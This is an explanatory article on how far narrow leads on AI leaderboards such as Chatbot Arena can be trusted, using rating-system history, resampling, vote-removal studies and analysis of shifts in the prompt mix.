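| Whole-history rating, which re-estimates every player's past strengths | 55.79% |

The server matches players of similar strength, which keeps all the figures low. The differences are small, but with this many games, any difference above about 0.09 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. Coulom was surprised that the fixed-strength model beat Elo and Glicko, because many of the players were beginners who improved a lot during the test. The fixed-strength model had the advantage of using every game in full. It also applied mild shrinkage by starting each player with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent.

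In 2010 the statistician Jeff Sonas and the competition site Kaggle held a public contest to improve on Elo's forecasts of chess games. *How I won the "Chess Ratings – Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (Sismanis, 2010) describes the design. Entrants received past results for about 8,000 players and had to forecast some 8,000 games from the following five months. Kaggle posted each entry's score on a fifth of those games to a public leaderboard, but it chose the winner using secret scores on the other four fifths.

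Sismanis reports that the entries that dominated the public leaderboard in a ratings contest did not do as well on the hidden games. Entrants could adjust their methods and resubmit, so some had fitted chance results in the roughly 1,600 public games. This is an example of the winner's curse, and it was visible only because the organisers had held back fresh games.

The winning method, Elo++, gave each player a single rating, as Elo does. It chose the ratings that minimised the forecasting error on past games, with more weight on recent ones, plus a penalty for each rating's distance from the average rating of that player's opponents. This penalty, which statisticians call regularisation, has the same effect as shrinkage and kept players with few games close to their opponents' average rating. Elo++ had an error of 0.69356 on the hidden games (lower is better), ahead of entries that used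 standard Elo, Glicko and Microsoft's TrueSkill.

The Elo++ ratings also bear on narrow leads, because they put roughly the same players at the top as the official Elo list, but in a different order. Viswanathan Anand was first on the Elo list with 2801 points and second on the Elo++ list with 2802. Glickman's system competed in a later contest sponsored by Deloitte and the chess federation FIDE. Glickman similarly tuned its settings by rating players on 129 months of games and forecasting the next three months.

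### Where the comparison with models holds

Some of the reversion between sports seasons happens because teams change. Players age, get injured or move to other clubs, and the four leagues deliberately help their weakest teams, which tend to get the first choice of new players. A language model with fixed weights does not change as long as the company keeps serving the same version. The Hardball Times notes that if teams never changed, discarding old results would only lose information, and Coulom considers rating systems that assume fixed strength suitable for computers. Arena's pooling of old votes with new ones is therefore sound as far as the model itself is concerned.

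Models also have far more results than athletes. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) compared rating systems on eight datasets, in which the average tennis player had about 53 matches, the average chess player 125 games, and the average model on Chatbot Arena about 23,000 battles. But top models are also much closer together than baseball teams. If the leading models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a rough estimate from the models in fourth to twenty-first place, luck and real differences contribute equally to the spread in measured scores at about 4,500 votes. Carbon, with 4,273 votes, would then be about as well measured as a baseball team after 70 games. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the two contribute equally at about 1,100 votes, and Carbon's total is equivalent to about 270 games, or a season and two thirds. With tens of thousands of battles,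 a 20-point lead is fairly secure, but a 4-point lead can still be mostly luck.

Conditions are less stable for models than for baseball teams. A baseball team playing at home beats an equal opponent 54% of the time, according to Lopez and colleagues, which corresponds to 28 Arena points. That is much larger than any narrow lead, but a rating system can subtract the effect because the schedule shows which team was at home. The starting pitcher also changes from game to game, which Lopez and colleagues suggest is why baseball results vary so much around the teams' average strengths. Prompts have a similar effect on Arena, because a model may be stronger at code than at poetry. This effect averages out only while the mixture of prompts stays the same. Baseball teams rotate their pitchers regularly, but Arena's visitors type whatever they like, and the site changed the mixture when it began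 counting battles drawn from ordinary chats.

Tang and colleagues show that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, Elo's order can depend on which competitors meet. They rejected that model in all eight datasets they tested, including Arena's, though for Arena the departure seems small in practice. On a measure of forecast error where a coin toss scores 0.693 and lower is better, Elo scored 0.6607 on Arena, and a system that used only the past results between the two models in question scored 0.6619. One number per model therefore forecast battles at least as well as the head-to-head record. Still, 129 models form 8,256 pairs, and Arena has only about 180 votes per pair on average, far too few to detect a narrow head-to-head advantage directly. A league fixes its schedule in advance, but Arena's field changes with every release, so a narrow lead there could reverse even if neither model changed.

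Sports results also include the margin of victory, which predicts later results better than the win alone does. A vote on Arena contains nothing comparable beyond the option of a tie. More importantly, everyone agrees on who won a baseball game, even when the better team lost. If experienced programmers prefer Carbon's answers and schoolteachers prefer Argon's, neither group is wrong. The true gap between two models therefore depends on whose preferences we measure, whereas the gap between two baseball teams depends on who would win under one set of rules.

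## Resampling, splitting and removing votes already collected

Most readers of a leaderboard cannot collect more votes, but they can reanalyze the existing ones. An analyst can resample the votes, choose the leader on one half of them and score it on the other half, or remove a few votes and see whether the order changes. This work is inexpensive because the models do not have to answer anything again, and several groups have done it on public data.

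### Drawing new samples from old results

If we could repeat a test thousands of times with new tasks, we could measure the winner's curse directly, as the average difference between each winner's score and its true level. Xu and colleagues imitate those repeats by drawing tasks at random from the existing results, a technique that statisticians call the bootstrap. They start with a table that has one row for each task and one column for each model. The correction then takes six steps:

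1. Draw m rows at random from the table's N rows, putting each row back before drawing the next. Xu and colleagues set m to N to the power 0.9, so a test with 805 tasks gives draws of 412.
2. Rank the models on those rows alone and note which comes first.
3. Take that model's score in the draw and subtract its score on the whole table. The difference is the amount by which the draw flattered its own winner.
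4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a small draw is noisier than the full table and flatters its winner more.
6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Recording the model in second or tenth place instead of first gives a correction for that rank. Each draw takes whole rows, so two models that tend to fail the same hard tasks also tend to do so in the draws.

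The draws have to be smaller than the table because the gaps in the table already contain luck. If each draw had all N rows, a model that leads partly by luck would win too often. Smaller draws add noise, so models that are nearly equal often trade places. But if the draws are too small, the noise also hides real differences and the correction becomes too large. This can happen even at the standard setting. When Xu and colleagues simulated two models with a true difference of 10 percentage points on 500 tasks, luck inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18.

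The correction does better when the top models are close. Xu and colleagues generated 100 artificial leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. On average, the winner's score was too high by 1.41 percentage points before the correction and by 0.21 after it. Resampling all N rows left an error of 0.46 points, and an empirical Bayes estimate left 1.10. That estimate used a single prior for all 173 models, so it probably had the problem described earlier, in which weak models make large gaps look normal.

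The winner's root-mean-square error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes the average inflation but does not adjust for whether this particular winner was luckier than most.

### Picking the leader on one half, scoring it on the other

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks, 13 of which are not pairwise. Five of the 13 are versions of SWE-bench, which counts the software issues a model resolves. Three are parts of Tau2-Bench, which grades simulated customer-service cases. Four are LiveBench accuracy scores, one for each of three subjects and one for the three combined. The last is WildBench, in which an AI judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10.

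Only AlpacaEval 2 compares answers in pairs. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline model and records each preference as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a win or loss. The method would not work on Arena's votes without changes, because each prompt goes to only two models and nearly every cell of the table would be empty.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, 200 times per benchmark. Each time, they ranked the models and calculated the correction using only one half, then scored the same models on the other. The leader's score was on average 2.38 percentage points higher on the half used for ranking, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73. For second place, the error fell from 1.43 to 0.74. These figures take the absolute value of each benchmark's average error, then average across the 14 benchmarks. Half a benchmark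 is noisier than a whole one, so the inflation on a full leaderboard would be smaller by a factor of about √2, or roughly 1.7 points.

The resamples also show how firmly a model holds its rank. Xu and colleagues count how often each model lands at each rank and give it an interval that covers the middle 80% of those outcomes. They then go down the board from the top, adding models to the leading tier as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The two benchmarks with AI judges gave these results:

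| | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the results | August 2025 | August 2024 |
| Prompts | 805 | 988 |
| Models | 208 | 63 |
| Leader's published score | 77.83% | 79.81% |
| Leader's corrected score | 77.29% | 79.71% |
| Models in the leading tier | 3 | 2 |
| Models in the leading tier with 99% intervals | 5 | 6 |
| Split test: leader's error before correction | 0.96 points | 0.14 points |
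| Split test: leader's error after correction | 0.11 points | −0.03 points |

On AlpacaEval, inflation from 77.29% to 77.83% against the same opponent is worth about 5 Arena points, which is small but about the size of the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. WildBench's leader needed almost no correction but still shared its tier with another model, so the order at the top can be uncertain even when a score is accurate.

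These figures describe the leader's score, but a lead also depends on the runner-up's. Xu and colleagues report the split-test error separately for each position, so we can subtract the runner-up's average error from the leader's to get the average change in the lead. On AlpacaEval, the leader's score fell by 0.96 points on the second half and the runner-up's rose by 0.32, so the lead shrank by 1.28 points. That is equivalent to roughly 13 Arena points, in a test of about 400 instructions.

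The lead also shrank in eleven other benchmarks, and the typical loss across all twelve was about 1.3 points. In the airline part of Tau2-Bench, the leader and the runner-up lost equal amounts, so the lead did not change. On LiveBench's combined score, the lead grew by 3.7 points. The leader there came first in 99% of resamples, so its position owed little to luck, while second place went to whichever of several close rivals had done well on that half. Selection can therefore make a clear leader look less dominant than it is by inflating the runner-up's score.

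The split test measures scores rather than how often the same model comes first in both halves. Xu and colleagues simulated testing two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, and the worse model won 43.4% of the time. Two such tests would therefore agree on the winner only about 51% of the time. Rankings on real leaderboards can be just as uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. In the resamples, they came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, while the third-place entry came first 26.4% of the time.

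### Finding the votes that decide first place

Removing votes asks a different question, namely how few of them hold the leader in place. Trying every combination is impossible. According to MIT News' *Study*, an article about this research, there are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. Huang and colleagues avoid the search by estimating each vote's effect from a single fit of the Bradley–Terry model. If the other models' strengths stay fixed, removing one battle changes a model's strength by about

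(expected result − actual result) / (sum of p × (1 − p) over the model's battles)

The actual and expected results mean the same as in Elo's formula, and p is the win rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for each battle. Removing a loss raises the model's strength, especially if the loss was surprising. A loss adds 0.5 to the numerator if the opponent is equally strong, and 0.9 if the model should beat that opponent nine times in ten. The denominator grows with the number of battles, so each vote matters less when a model has many. The full calculation also accounts for each vote's effect on the other models' strengths.

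Huang and colleagues take the leader and its closest rival, estimate how much each vote in the dataset adds to the gap between them, and remove the votes that add the most. They then refit the full Bradley–Terry model without those votes and check whether the order has changed. If it has not, they try the next closest rival. The refit is exact, so every reversal they report is real. The search can still miss reversals, because some votes have little effect individually but a large effect together. The search took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

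They ran the method on public data from Arena and its sister sites, on MT-bench, and on two sports for comparison:

| Data | Who decided the winner | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | Game score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
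| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis (ATP) | Match score | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Expert raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the table, first place was slightly harder to overturn with AI judges than with human judges on Chatbot Arena, but easier on MT-bench. Lower ranks could change just as easily. Among the human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing three changed which models were in the top five, and removing one changed which were in the top ten.

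Basketball is near the top of the table even though individual basketball games are easier to forecast than baseball games. The dataset covers every NBA season, so each team has one strength averaged over its whole history, and the best teams' averages are close together.

Rankings based on confidence intervals also changed when a few votes were removed. Under Arena's older rule, which published only each model's best possible rank, removing 29 of the 57,477 votes changed which models tied for first place. On Search Arena, removing 25 votes was enough to change the tied group, while replacing the single leader took 61. The tied group changed with fewer removals because a slight shift in the edge of an interval can add or remove a model.

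### The two votes between two versions of GPT-4

The top two models in the Chatbot Arena data were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which ranked first before two votes were removed, but both of those votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second and moved up to first.

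In one of these battles, a visitor asked how to write Python classes that other people could install with pip. GPT-4-0125-preview gave a full set of steps with working code, but the visitor preferred a shorter, unfinished answer from Vicuna-13b, a much weaker model. In the other battle, a computer science student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview suggested a compiler, a memory allocator and similar projects. The student preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, another weak model, which listed chatbots and recommendation systems, projects that have little to do with C++.

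Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, which judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4-0125-preview's answer in each. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggested to MIT News that the voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention", or could not tell which answer was better.

The votes may well be mistakes, but that does not mean GPT-4-0125-preview should rank first. The method selects results that hurt the second-placed model, and surprising losses hurt most, so it will tend to pick out odd-looking votes in any dataset. GPT-4-1106-preview presumably had surprising losses too, and those stayed in the data, so the removal does not correct the ranking. A fair clean-up would apply the same rule to every model's votes, regardless of the effect on the ranking.

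### A thin margin and a likely reversal

Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the ranking, but that doesn't mean the ranking would change under any new test. The result measures how few votes must be removed to reverse the order. Suppose two models have met 10,000 times without a tie, with 5,050 wins for A and 4,950 for B. Removing 101 of A's wins, about 1% of the votes, puts B ahead.

If the models were equal, the difference between their win totals would vary from test to test with a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100, so A's lead is one standard error. With a million votes, 500,500 of them for A, the lead and the standard deviation would both be 1,000, so the lead would again be one standard error. But removing 1,001 of A's wins, or 0.1% of all votes, would now be enough to reverse it.

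The chance that a repeat of the same size agrees with the original is the same in both cases, about 76% before any shrinkage. The share of votes to remove has fallen tenfold only because there are more votes. For two models that meet head to head, that share is approximately

z / √n

where z is the lead in standard errors and n is the number of battles. Even a lead of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, disappears after removing 0.2% of a million votes. A tiny percentage is what we should expect whenever the data are plentiful and the leaders are close.

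The percentage also depends on votes that don't involve the leaders. On the 16 November board, removing one of Carbon's wins over an equal opponent would lower its score by about 0.08 points, so removing about 50 such wins would erase its 4-point lead over Argon. Those 50 wins are 1.2% of Carbon's 4,273 votes but 0.0005% of the board's 9.2 million votes, most of which compare other models.

Huang and colleagues found the same dependence on the gap in their own data. When they deleted every battle involving the second-placed model, the leader's nearest rival was further behind, and changing first place took 38 removals instead of 2. When they deleted the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63. They suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. It also has only six models, so the leader is less likely to have a close rival. Comparing the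 datasets cannot separate these explanations.

Besides removing the most damaging votes, Huang and colleagues removed votes at random to see the effect of ordinary variation, running 100 trials for each dataset. When they removed 1% of the votes, the leader on Chatbot Arena stayed first in 77 trials, and the leaders on all the other datasets stayed first in all 100. When they removed 0.1%, the Chatbot Arena leader stayed first in 97 trials.

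These trials are a much weaker test than collecting new votes. Randomly removing 1% of the votes moves a lead by about a tenth of its standard error, while the lead in a new set of votes differs from the old one by about 1.4 standard errors, because both sets contain sampling error. If 1% removal changed the leader in 23 trials out of 100, the lead was probably only about 0.07 standard errors. The trials with 0.1% removal give an estimate of about 0.06. A new set of votes of the same size, from the same crowd, would then put the same version of GPT-4 first about 52% of the time.

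Even if a leader keeps its lead in all 100 trials, that is also weak evidence that the lead will persist, because the reversal rate could still be up to about 3%. That rate is consistent with a lead of 0.19 standard errors, which would give the leader only a 55% chance of winning a repeat. The size of a narrow lead and its margin of error are better guides to whether it will persist than either kind of removal.

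Broderick told MIT News that if two or three votes out of tens of thousands decide first place, nobody can assume the leader will consistently outperform the others in use. She is right about the two GPT-4 versions because they were almost exactly tied, and the random trials support her. But the same method would also find a small set of decisive votes behind a lead that would very probably persist.

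### Adding, reversing and randomising votes

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the method of Huang and colleagues to adding votes and reversing existing ones, as well as removing them. They then refitted the model to confirm the effect. On the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, they changed first place by removing 5 votes, reversing 3 or adding 9. Reversing usually requires about half as many votes as removing, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. On the expert ratings from MT-bench, they had to remove 92 votes or reverse 46 to change first place.

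They changed the leader on Chatbot Arena by removing 5 votes, while Huang and colleagues did it by removing 2. On Webdev Arena the counts were 179 and 18. Both groups confirmed their reversals by refitting, so each count is an upper limit on the smallest number of removals that would change the leader. Because a different shortcut may find a smaller set, a high count does not prove that a margin is wide, although a low count does prove that it is thin.

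One of their tests comes closer to ordinary data collection. They chose which two models would meet but always gave the win to the one with the higher score. Adding nine such results still changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena, because a rating also depends on which opponents a model has met. On MT-bench, Vision Arena and Webdev Arena, adding such results did not change the leader, even when the additions came to 5% of the data.

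Reversing two models' ranking by a clear margin takes more changes to the votes than just swapping their order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked at neighbouring models on each leaderboard and counted the votes they had to remove to put the lower model so far ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, it took 2 removals to swap their order and 19 to separate their intervals. Averaged over all the datasets and types of change, separating the intervals took about 13 times as many changes as swapping the order.

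The ranking as a whole was much more stable than individual positions in it. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Reversing 30 votes, chosen to disrupt the order of all 64 models on Chatbot Arena as much as possible, lowered tau to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Changing 30 votes at random left tau close to 1. Because most pairs are far apart, a high tau for a whole leaderboard gives almost no information about its narrow leads.

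Removing a model can change rankings more than removing votes. Sites retire old models, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues imitated this on Chatbot Arena by deleting the model whose removal they expected to have the largest effect, along with its battles, which made up 6.2% of the data. This moved 28 of the other models, one of them by 10 places, and changed which models were in the top ten. Retiring a typical model would probably have a smaller effect.

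Influence calculations can also show how a dishonest voter could affect a ranking, but the fragility of honest votes is a separate matter. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, considered voters who are neither careful nor dishonest but simply don't care. They took the same Chatbot Arena data, replaced a share of the votes with random ones, and followed three models in the middle and lower parts of the board:

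| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5%, then rose above its starting point at 10%. This uneven movement looks like noise. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so their scores were already uncertain, and a small change in score can move a model past several neighbours.

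Random votes systematically pull every win rate towards 50%. If a tenth of the votes are random, a true win rate of 52.9% becomes 52.6% on average, which reduces a 20-point lead to about 18 points without reversing it. Some real voters click carelessly, so Arena's published gaps are probably a little smaller than the gaps that careful voters alone would produce. How much smaller is unknown, because Zhao and colleagues found no study that measures the share of careless voters.

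Random votes also add noise. When two models are equally matched, a real vote is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so replacing a vote with a coin toss is like asking another visitor. Replacing a tenth of the votes therefore moves a score about √0.1, or a third, as far as replacing all of them would, so a complete fresh sample from the same crowd would be a harsher test than the one that moved these models five places. The comparison is only approximate for uneven matches, where random votes also favour the weaker model.

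### The limits of reusing old votes

Resampling, splitting and removing votes cannot show how a result would change with different kinds of voters or questions, because these methods only reuse votes already collected. If visitors to Arena like Carbon's style more than other people do, Carbon's advantage will tend to appear in both halves of a random split, in resamples, and after random removals. In the notation used for the shrinkage formula, reused votes help to estimate s², the variance due to sampling, but not h², the variance that comes from moving to a different setting.

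An analyst can partly account for differences between groups of tasks by resampling whole groups instead of single results. SWE-bench tasks come from a limited number of software projects, and a model may do well on one project's code and poorly on another's. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which all the tasks from one project moved up or down together. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction to the leader's score hardly changed, but the leading tier shrank from 13 models to 4. On the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, they grouped cases by three types of issue. The correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, and the leader came first in 75.5% of resamples instead of 94.3%.

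They treat these results as stress tests because there are so few groups. Grouping Arena's votes by visitor or week in the same way would account for differences among the visitors and weeks in the data, but it would not show what happens when a new kind of visitor arrives.

The AlpacaEval and WildBench resamples also reuse saved answers and saved judgments from AI judges. Xu and colleagues note that generating new answers or running the judge again could change the scores, and that this needs a separate check. They used AlpacaEval's raw win rate, which does not adjust for answer length. If the judge favoured long answers, a model that wrote long answers would have benefited in both halves of every split.

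## Testing leads on new prompts

The split tests by Xu and colleagues ranked models on some prompts from a list, then scored each leader on held-back prompts from the same list. A new prompt set may contain more code, more languages or harder questions, any of which can change the true gap between two models.

### Votes on similar prompts

A model's score depends on which prompts people happened to type as well as on who voted. Suppose models A and B are equal overall, but A's chance of winning varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so A might win 60% of votes on one prompt and 40% on another. Two votes on the same prompt then tend to agree, and the second adds less information than the first. If n votes are spread evenly with m on each prompt, they carry as much information as this number of votes on unrelated prompts:

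n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. It equals the variance between prompts divided by the variance of a single vote, or 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. With one vote on each of 1,000 prompts, A's win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. With 20 votes on each of 50 prompts, the standard error is 2.1 points, the same as for 568 independent votes. Even unlimited votes on those 50 prompts could not bring it below 1.4 points, or about 10 Arena points, because 50 prompts is a small sample. A margin of error that treats every vote as independent would keep shrinking toward zero as votes were added.

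Arena largely avoids this problem because almost none of its prompts go to more than one pair of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 battles. But people often ask similar things. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* measured how close prompts were in meaning across 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day.

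Many of the repeated prompts were greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data, or came from one visitor trying the same prompt on several pairs of models. Others were trick questions used to test models, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Trick questions became more common when a company released a new model, and fresh prompts were noticeably scarcer in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. A new model's early votes, cast while its lead is in the news, may therefore contain more trick questions than an older model's.

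Votes also cluster within conversations. LMArena (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, studied votes from April to July 2025, when the site had begun to let visitors continue a conversation after voting. For each follow-up, the site drew two new models and gave both the previous winner's answer as context. About 30% of votes came from follow-ups, one conversation produced 118 votes, and every vote counted toward the scores. Because the models changed each time, a long conversation contributed votes to many pairs of models.

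Counting follow-ups lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash fell less when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. A narrow lead could therefore depend on how many visitors sent follow-ups and which models wrote the earlier answers.

### How a change in the mix reverses a lead

Two models can trade places without either of them changing. Suppose A wins 45% of battles with B on coding prompts and 52% on everything else. If 20% of prompts are about coding, A's overall win rate is

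0.20 × 45% + 0.80 × 52% = 50.6%

which is a lead of about 4 Arena points. If the coding share rises to 35%, the win rate becomes

0.35 × 45% + 0.65 × 52% = 49.6%

and B leads by about 3 points. The order reverses when coding reaches 28.6% of prompts. A board that pooled equal numbers of votes from the two periods would have a coding share of 27.5% and would still show A ahead, by half a point, even though B was winning more of the current battles.

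The lead changes by the shift in the mix multiplied by the difference between the two win rates. Here that is 0.15 × 7, or about 1 percentage point, which is about 7 Arena points. The same shift would erase a 20-point lead only if the win rates differed by more than 19 percentage points. Changes in the mix are therefore a serious threat to a 4-point lead but a much smaller one to a 20-point lead.

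Arena's prompt mix has changed by more than this. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian prompts rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. In LMArena's data for 2025, coding and other hard prompts grew, while mathematics and creative writing declined. Prompts that test instruction following also dropped sharply, but most of that drop came from a switch to a stricter AI model for labelling prompts.

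Some Arena prompts recur from one month to the next. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. In January, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word, or 9% counting near-identical wording. Votes from the next month therefore test a lead on mostly new prompts of a similar kind, while votes from two years later may come from a very different mix.

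The mix of tasks also affects models that have left the site. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with model B beating model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the task that favoured B, and the next 1,000 moved toward the other. When D stayed for all 2,000 battles, the Bradley–Terry model gave one ranking. When D left halfway, its early losses still counted but it had no later battles to offset them, and the final ranking put B and C higher and A and D lower. The simulated win rates are far more lopsided than those between leading models, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

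### The same models in different categories

Arena sorts prompts into categories and ranks the models separately in each. On 22 November 2026, 16% of the text board's votes were in creative writing and 33% were in software and IT. Each category's board has its own scale, so only gaps between models within a column are comparable.

| Model | All prompts | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
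| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 (1st) | 1518 (4th) | 1549 (1st) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 (2nd) | 1521 (2nd) | 1548 (2nd) |
| Muse Wonder | 1512 (4th) | 1488 (12th) | 1545 (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 (5th) | 1518 (3rd) | 1534 (9th) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 (8th) | 1525 (1st) | 1527 or less (below 15th) |

Carbon led Argon by 7 points overall and by 1 point in software, but trailed by 3 in creative writing. Most of its overall lead must therefore come from other kinds of prompts or from luck.

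Some of these differences are too large to be luck. If a model's votes are spread across categories like everyone else's, the smaller vote counts in each category widen a margin of ±5 on the general board to about ±9 in software and ±12 in creative writing. Muse Wonder and Opus 5.5 each had a margin of ±6 on the general board a few days earlier, which implies margins of about ±15 in creative writing and ±21 on the gap between them. Muse Wonder went from 5 points ahead of Opus 5.5 to 30 behind, a change well outside that margin. For Carbon and Argon, the margin on the creative-writing gap is about ±28, so the change from +7 to −3 could easily be luck.

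A wider count is possible from the Arena boards. Among the general board's top fifteen models, 86 pairs were less than 20 points apart without being tied. A model missing from a category's top fifteen must rank below every model in it, which settles the order of nearly all these pairs:

| Lead on the general board | Same order in creative writing | Same order in software and IT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 points | 42 of 53 pairs (79%) | 33 of 52 pairs (63%) |
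| 10 to 19 points | 24 of 30 pairs (80%) | 29 of 30 pairs (97%) |
| All narrow leads | 66 of 83 pairs (80%) | 62 of 82 pairs (76%) |

In software, leads of 10 points or more nearly always kept their direction, while smaller leads did so only somewhat more than half the time. In creative writing, the size of a lead made no difference to whether it held, because Muse Wonder fell so far and Fable 5.2 rose so far. Of the 17 reversals, 12 involved one or both of these models. Because the pairs share models, the 83 pairs are much weaker evidence than 83 separate tests would be.

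These percentages probably overstate how often a lead would persist on new prompts. The general board already includes the category's votes, so a model that got lucky in software gained on both boards. But some leads reverse only because a category has few votes. Repeating the count on many dates would give a firmer figure, and this is possible because Arena released the full history of its published boards, including the categories, in April 2026.

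### Expert prompts

Arena Expert is the hardest of these comparisons for a narrow lead. The board, introduced in November 2025, counts only the most difficult prompts from expert users, which Arena says make up about 5.5% of all prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the two boards on 1 December 2025 for the 139 models that scored at least 1300.

xAI's Grok 4.1 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 1465 points to 1460 on the general board but trailed it by 1440 to 1545 on the Expert board. Grok's expected win rate against Opus 4.5 was therefore 50.7% on ordinary prompts and about 35% on expert ones. By 22 November 2026, the order on the general board had also reversed, with Opus 4.5 in 54th place and Grok 4.1 in 69th, though by then the site had changed its mix of prompts and both models had faced many new opponents.

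LMArena chose this pair because it was striking. It also published a measure for all the models, the "expert advantage", which is how far a model's score on expert prompts is above or below what its general score would suggest. The median was +15 points for "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and −9 for the others. Because of this 24-point difference, a typical model without thinking that had a narrow lead of less than 20 points over a typical thinking model on the general board would trail it on Expert. There were exceptions, including Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points without thinking and about 52 with it.

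The expert advantages also allow a rough estimate of how often narrow leads persist in general. A lead on the general board reverses on Expert if the trailing model's expert advantage exceeds the leader's by more than the lead. The published advantages range from −70 to +85 across 139 models, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points if they are normally distributed, though a few extreme models may have widened the range. With a standard deviation of 20 to 30 points, a 10-point lead on the general board would persist on Expert about 60% to 64% of the time, and a 5-point lead about 55% to 57%.

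Part of that instability is noise. A model with a margin of ±5 points on the general board would have about ±21 on Expert. A true 10-point lead between two such models would then appear reversed on Expert about a quarter of the time, even if their relative strength were the same on experts' prompts. Small boards can be even noisier. On 15 December 2025, the leader of one Arena category board was 7 points ahead. The board had 51,497 votes, but the leader had only 377, which gave it a margin of ±33 points and a rank spread of 1–23. The 105-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 is far too large for noise to explain.

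The pattern continued with newer models. traeai's *The top 5 labs in Text Arena rankings by category* reproduces a May 2026 Arena post comparing the best models from five companies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second overall and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 High fourth, but GPT-5.5 High ranked higher in the Expert category. Meta's Muse Spark, third overall, lagged on expert tasks, mathematics and longer questions. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model for specialist work.

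Arena's categories re-sort votes it already has, and Expert changes the people as well as the prompts, since its prompts come from expert users who then vote on the answers. A cleaner test would give the same two models newly written prompts and keep the same raters. Other sites could supply the prompts. Scale Labs, for instance, runs its own battles on SEAL Showdown and has analysed 108,176 prompts from it. Comparing how the same models rank there and on Arena would also change the raters, but the two rankings would use separate votes.

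### Training on Arena's prompts

Companies receive the prompts that Arena sends to their models, and they can train on similar questions. A company's lead may then persist on next month's Arena prompts but disappear on prompts from elsewhere. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes an experiment on this question. It also estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

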